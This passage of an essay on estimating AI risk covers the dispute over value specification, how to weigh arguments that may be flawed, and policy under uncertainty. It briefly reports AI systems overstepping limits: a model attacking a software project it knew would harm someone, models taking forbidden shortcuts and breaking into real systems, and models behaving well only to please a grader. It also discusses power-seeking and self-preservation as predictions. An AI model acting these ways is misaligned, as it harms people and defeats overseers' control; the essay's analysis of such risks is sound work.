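Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human wishes, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Bostrom's book supports them, since he wrote that the AI with the electrodes may well understand that its programmers meant something else. Barnett answered that he was talking about how hard it would be to specify values, and that he had never accused them of predicting a failure to understand.

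The dispute mixes three predictions:

- AI will not understand what people want. This is false of today's models in most ordinary situations, but Bostrom did not predict it.
- People will find it extremely hard to specify what they want in a form AI can use. This now looks too pessimistic, since developers write instructions in plain English and models usually interpret them sensibly.
- An AI that understands what people want may not care. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence yet.

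Barnett seems right about specification, and Yudkowsky seems right that understanding is not enough. When researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually recognised that its attack on a software project would harm a real person, but in replays it still carried out the attack. This shows that a model can cause harm it is able to recognise, though it does not show that a superintelligence would.

The prediction about specification failed, which should lower the confidence of anyone who relied on it. In the 2023 survey, 54% of researchers said the risk that an advanced AI may follow a request to the letter and still not do what people want was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Some of them may have worried about specifying what people want, and others about an AI that does not care what people want. A theorist who says that progress on specification changes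 nothing should be able to show that their estimate never depended on it.

Armstrong and colleagues found two other testable predictions in the fictional dialogues in Kurzweil's 1999 book. The first is that people will attribute feelings to AIs even when the AIs are not humanlike. This was a safe prediction, because people had already believed that simple chatbots were sentient. The second is that ordinary social ties will hold a mixed society of humans and AIs together. This prediction is much more relevant to what a superintelligence would want, and it has not been settled.

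### How much a good record carries over

The organisers of the 2022 tournament planned to compare forecasters' short-run accuracy with their accuracy over decades. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives 2024, 2030 and 2050 as the dates for this comparison, so the most useful results are a long way off.

One early result favours the experts. In 2022 the tournament's experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while its superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, earlier than either group had thought likely.

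Someone who trusted the two groups equally before the Olympiad result would have put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1.7%, halfway between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. If accuracy about the Olympiad were a perfect guide to accuracy about extinction, the likelihood ratio of 8.6 / 2.3 would raise the weight on the experts from 50% to 79%, and the estimate to about 2.4%. If there were only a 10% chance that it was any guide at all, the weight would rise to about 53%, and the estimate to less than 1.8%.

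One question about mathematics is very little evidence of forecasting skill. A hundred would be much better evidence of skill at forecasting mathematics, but they would barely change the 10%, because that figure depends on how similar the two subjects are. A forecaster who is excellent at predicting what AI will be able to do could still be poor at predicting what it will want.

Questions about how AI systems behave should carry over better. In the 2023 survey, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. That prediction can be checked in about a year, although judges will need a way to find out what the true reasons were.

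## How to set and state confidence when direct tests are impossible

Nobody has a track record of predicting what a superintelligence would want, so a reader mostly has to judge the arguments. A persuasive argument might conclude that, given its premises, a superintelligence would very probably seek power. It would be a mistake to adopt that "very probably" as one's own credence, because it leaves out the chance that the argument is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point about risk estimates. When an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the result is the chance of a disaster if the calculation is sound, so the chance that the calculation is wrong has to be estimated separately.

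### The chance that the argument is wrong

Let X be the prediction and let A mean that the argument for it is sound. The probability of X is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose someone thinks that a sound argument would make power-seeking 95% likely. They are 60% sure that the argument is sound, and would put power-seeking at 10% if it were not. (These figures are invented, like the others in the worked examples below.) Their credence should be

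0.95 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61

The 10% is easy to get wrong. It should be the probability the person would give the conclusion on other grounds if they learned that the argument had failed. It should not be zero, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and it should not automatically be 50% either.

The formula shows that extreme confidence is hard to justify. Barnett and colleagues quote Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Suppose a sound argument would make this claim certain, and a reader would give the claim a 10% chance of being true without the argument. To be 99% confident in the claim, the reader has to be about 99% sure the argument is sound.

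Extreme doubt has the same problem. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Someone might also have an argument that puts Catastrophic Goal Pursuit at one in a million. If they allow a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the claim at 5% if it is, their credence should be about one in 2,000.

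Ord and colleagues say the correction matters mainly for such extreme probabilities, and might only change 10% to 10.001%. That is true when the argument is very unlikely to be flawed, but when it has a 40% chance of being unsound, as in the first example, the correction is large even for moderate probabilities.

They also distinguish three places where an argument can fail:

- The theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats it from inside.
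- The model may leave something out. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.
- The calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The theorems about power-seeking combine a theory that a capable agent acts to get the outcomes it prefers, a model that treats the agent's goals as random, and a calculation, which is the proof. If a reader gives the theory 70%, the model 50% assuming the theory is right, and the proof 99%, the chance that all three hold is 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.99, or 34.7%. Having a computer check the proof would raise this only to 35%. Evidence about how training shapes goals would help far more, because it bears on the 50% given to the model.

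Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no model can be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were, so anyone who follows the advice of Ord and colleagues has to guess. This is true, and the 60% and the 10% in the first example are both guesses. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values can't be obtained, but reply that rough ones are enough to show when a stated probability is too extreme.

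Past errors also give some idea of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. They also describe a safety report for a particle collider in New York that treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, overlooking that nobody would be here to notice if it had not survived. The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed the mistake. Arguments about superintelligence probably fail more often than biomedical papers do. For years, many writers cited theorems that supposedly show that traders can exploit any agent that does not maximise expected utility, until Thornley looked for such a theorem and found none.

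### When several arguments agree

A second argument helps most if it could still be right when the first is wrong. Ord and colleagues praise a later safety analysis that addressed the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create dangerous black holes. Physicists argued that any such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth. If both arguments failed and the black holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed certain dense stars long ago, yet astronomers can still see those stars.

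Suppose a reader has two arguments for power-seeking, each with a 60% chance of being sound. Power-seeking is 95% likely if at least one argument is sound and 10% likely if neither is. With only one of the arguments, the reader's credence should be 61%. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and adding the second should raise the credence to about 81%. If both rely on one assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, the chance that both fail is about 31%, and the credence should rise only to about 68%.

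Most arguments about a superintelligence's goals tend to share assumptions. Omohundro's chess robot example, the theorems about power and the counting argument for schemers all assume that an AI will care about the future state of the world. If it doesn't, all three fail. Five arguments for the same conclusion may therefore provide much less than five times the evidence of one.

### Ranges and single numbers

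In the first example, the 10% is hard to defend. If it could be anything from 1% to 50%, the final credence could be anything from 57% to 77%. Someone who had to bet could treat every value from 1% to 50% as equally likely and use 67%. But if they reported only the 67%, nobody else could tell how much it depended on a guess.

Varying one input at a time shows which matters most. If the 10% stays fixed and the chance that the argument is sound rises from 40% to 80%, the result rises from 44% to 78%. So in this example, checking the argument would be more useful than working out what to believe if it fails.

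A range is also better when the possibilities differ by large factors. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages are misleading when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI but prefers to show the whole spread of possibilities. For example, if a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in ten thousand or one in a hundred, the average is 0.34%, which is 34 times the middle value and comes almost entirely from the highest one.

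Narayanan and Kapoor point out that common scoring rules encourage forecasters to overstate tiny risks. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while nobody can detect exaggeration of a tiny risk. A forecaster who finds a wide range of probabilities plausible therefore has a reason to report one near the top of that range.

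Two people can also give the same number and mean different things. One puts the chance of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit at 10% because all the evidence points to roughly that figure. The other thinks the answer to some unsettled question about training has a 90% chance of lowering the figure to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%, which also averages 10%. They should accept the same bets today, but the second person should pay much more for research on that question and expect to change their mind when the results come in.

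Ranges can be evasive too. A forecaster who says "between 1% and 99%" has ruled out almost nothing. A range is useful when its author explains which input it depends on and why that input could not fall outside the given limits.

### Can the theory fail a test?

Barnett and colleagues object that no one could notice if Yudkowsky and Soares's theory were wrong. They ask that the theory also predict something about the weaker systems that come before superintelligence, and they call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it does not. They agree that demanding to see a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, but have since maintained that their theory was compatible with both.

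In the comments on an Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader replies that logical arguments are evidence too, and that there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour to appear only in very capable systems. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a much more intelligent AI might too, even if current models cannot. The reader also complains that when researchers demonstrate such behaviour, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. S.K. argues that nobody catches models plotting to take over because no current model could survive without people, so a takeover would gain it nothing.

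Another defence is that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner who plays chess against a strong program can be sure of losing without being able to predict any of the program's moves. But the beginner's confidence comes from the program's record of beating people, and superintelligences have no record. The example shows that a theory can predict an outcome without predicting the steps before it, but it doesn't show that this theory predicts the right outcome.

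Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that waiting for direct evidence could be fatal. Developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that AIs will pass through many intermediate stages. They compare this to genetically engineering people to be more intelligent. After many generations the enhanced people might be able to defeat everyone else, but society would have had plenty of time to notice and correct problems. The comparison is reassuring only if AI develops slowly enough for people to react, and if problems at one stage are visible before the next.

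These replies explain why a theory might be true and still untested, but not why anyone should be very confident in it. If a theory predicts that dangerous behaviour will appear only in a superintelligence, the behaviour of current models, whether friendly or hostile, is not evidence for or against it. Its supporters are left with the confidence the argument gave them at the start.

A theory that predicts a behaviour without saying when it will appear can still gain or lose credence. Suppose someone gives 50% credence to a theory on which serious power-seeking is equally likely to first appear in any of the next ten generations of AI, and 50% to a rival theory on which it never appears. If three generations pass without it, that outcome had a probability of 70% under the first theory and 100% under the rival, so credence in the first theory should fall to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%. After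 nine generations without it, the credence should be about 9%. A defender who expects the behaviour only in the tenth generation would still be at 50%, but should state that expectation before the first generation appears.

In a 2022 series of essays, *More Is Different for AI*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommended using thought experiments alongside data on current models. He reasoned that larger models often acquire abilities that smaller ones showed no sign of, so a forecaster who only extends current trends will miss some important changes.

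Thought experiments have proved useful for suggesting what to test. Theorists described models that behave well only to please a grader before Højmark and colleagues measured something like this behavior in the later checkpoints of o3. But without the tests, no one could have known how strong the effect would be, or that another team would fail to find it in a different model.

### Four tools, applied to Omohundro's paper

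Armstrong and colleagues offer a more practical way to handle a theory that nobody can test directly. They recommend drawing out a claim that could prove false, stating the assumptions behind it, looking for evidence against it, and then widening the uncertainty accordingly.

Even abstract arguments can yield a testable claim. The philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that its formal system cannot prove. Nobody could test that argument directly, but people can test whether advanced AIs have trouble with self-reference, as Lucas's intuition suggests they will.

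Omohundro's paper suggests that an AI will take steps nobody asked for when they help with its task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested roughly this claim in their office experiments and found that models took forbidden shortcuts more often when the shortcuts were useful.

Armstrong and colleagues warn against extracting a claim that is stronger or weaker than the original to win the argument. Much of the dispute about whether Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is falsifiable is over what it predicts. Barnett and colleagues think it would most naturally predict AIs that people catch plotting to kill everyone. S.K. thinks it doesn't predict this of models that would gain nothing by plotting. The two sides could settle this by agreeing on a prediction in advance, such as how often models will exceed their permissions when this would help them and nobody seems to be watching.

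The next tool is to list a prediction's hidden assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues found several in the claim that AIs would very likely have Omohundro's drives. The table adds evidence that would help test each one.

| Assumption | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent AIs will lack the motives that restrain many people, or superintelligent people would lose them | Whether models trained on human text keep human restraints when breaking them would pay |
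| Becoming harder to exploit is worth the costs of becoming a maximiser | Whether inconsistencies fade as models improve, even when models may decline to choose |
| Realistic AIs are similar enough for general claims about them to hold | Whether models with very different training seek the same instrumental goals |
| The drives will be strong enough to override everything else | How much harm models will accept as a task becomes more important |

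Armstrong and colleagues looked for counterexamples among human beings, many of whom do not seek power. For predictions that extend a trend, they instead propose imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. They think Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, passes this test. They are more doubtful about Robin Hanson's forecast, which uses the dates of past economic revolutions to predict the next one, because a different climate or a shortage of coal in Europe could have changed those dates.

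This check is useful for trends in AI behaviour. In one set of experiments, larger models were more averse to outcomes that give an AI coercive power. The trend might well have been different if developers had trained the models on text full of admiration for conquerors, since *Alignment Pretraining* showed that training on documents about AI can change how a model behaves. The trend therefore supports predictions about models with similar training, but not about superintelligence in general.

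The last tool is to widen the uncertainty. Suppose a reader gives each of the four assumptions in the table a 70% chance. The chance that all four hold is 24% if the assumptions are independent and 70% if they always hold or fail together, and the truth is probably somewhere in between. If the reader would give the strong claim a 90% chance when all four hold and 20% otherwise, their credence in it should be between 37% and 69%. The weaker claim, that AIs could develop these drives, doesn't depend on any of the four assumptions and stays close to certain.

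Armstrong and colleagues also suggest a way to judge predictions by people without relevant expertise. A reader's opinion of a person tends to affect their opinion of the argument, so the reader should imagine that someone else wrote it, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. If the argument then seems much better or worse, the reader was judging the author. This would be a good habit in a debate where many people already have strong feelings about Yudkowsky or AI companies.

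### What to do with an uncertain answer

A credence of "somewhere between 37% and 69%" is not enough to decide what anyone should do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers argued for hours that the cold could make the seals on its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had said they were aiming for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100.

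On this view, people who want to set the risk from AI aside need a far stronger case than people who want to investigate it. Price compares this to a criminal trial, where the prosecution has the heavier burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI development because of a probability. They argue that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think nobody can justify such a probability. Thorstad likewise argues that the unprecedented policy interest in AI catastrophe needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the argument from power-seeking is not yet strong enough.

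Tarsney thinks precise probabilities are in a sense beside the point, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". That is surely right, but Tarsney does not claim the chance is 50%. Tarsney also leaves open whether an AI's values would make its power harmless, so a 50% chance of power-seeking would not mean a 50% chance of catastrophe.

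These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. Price is mostly discussing whether to take a risk seriously, and Narayanan and Kapoor whether to restrict what people may do. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and that a government is considering two measures:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth it if the risk is above |
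|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Halting development | 100 | 50% | 20% |

If reasonable estimates of the risk run from 2% to 15%, testing is worth it and a halt is not, wherever the true risk falls in that range, so the government can act without settling on one number. If the estimates run from 2% to 40%, testing is still worth it, but whether a halt is depends on the true risk, and the objections of Narayanan and Kapoor matter much more.

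The result also depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. If it would prevent all future generations from existing, and we count that as a loss of a million units, a halt is worth it at any risk above 0.02%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Price accepts that tiny probabilities would be a problem, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues argue that opposing fears cancel out when neither has a plausible mechanism. For example, dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it. Instrumental convergence at least describes a mechanism, so this argument does not remove the concern about AI.

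Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do good even if the risk were negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay raised two objections, and both seem right. The first was that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The second was that policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high.

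Another reader pointed out that a risk forecast depends on what people will do to prevent the risk. A forecaster might give a low chance of an asteroid disaster because people would deflect the asteroid, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme because of that forecast. For asteroids, we can at least estimate the risk if nobody acted. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A probability that an AI will seek power therefore means little unless its author says how hard developers are trying to prevent it.

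In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. They want a broad set of defences, of which giving AIs the right goals is only one, and think society's resilience is the most neglected of these. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can automate AI research, to get early warning of its effects.

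Much of this programme does not depend on knowing what an AI would want. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a reckless model or a power-seeking one. But resilience would help least against a superintelligence with near-absolute power within reach, and that is the case where Tarsney's argument most firmly supports predicting power-seeking. Someone who gives that case a substantial probability has reason to want more than Kapoor and colleagues propose.

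### Standards for making and judging predictions

- Attach each number to one claim. In Field's survey, about half the respondents expected self-preservation drives in advanced AIs, but this did not reveal how many expected a catastrophe.
- Say in advance what would lower the number. Nobody had done this before the search for reward-seeking in Olmo 3, so defenders of the theory could explain away the negative result.
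- Name the rival explanation and say what it predicts. A flattering chatbot fits both alien and human-like drives, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.
- Vary the description of the options and see whether the answer changes. In the example with ten end states, splitting shutdown into 91 versions turned it from a rare choice into the usual one.
- Ask what the result would have been in a model with different training. Anthropic's two versions of Mythos 5 differed in whether they had practised accepting that a task was impossible, so the behaviour of one was an unreliable guide to the other.
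- Let other people score old predictions. Kurzweil gave his own predictions a far higher score than the volunteers recruited by Armstrong and colleagues did.
- Withdraw an explanation publicly when it fails. Anthropic did this with its first account of why its models had broken into real systems.
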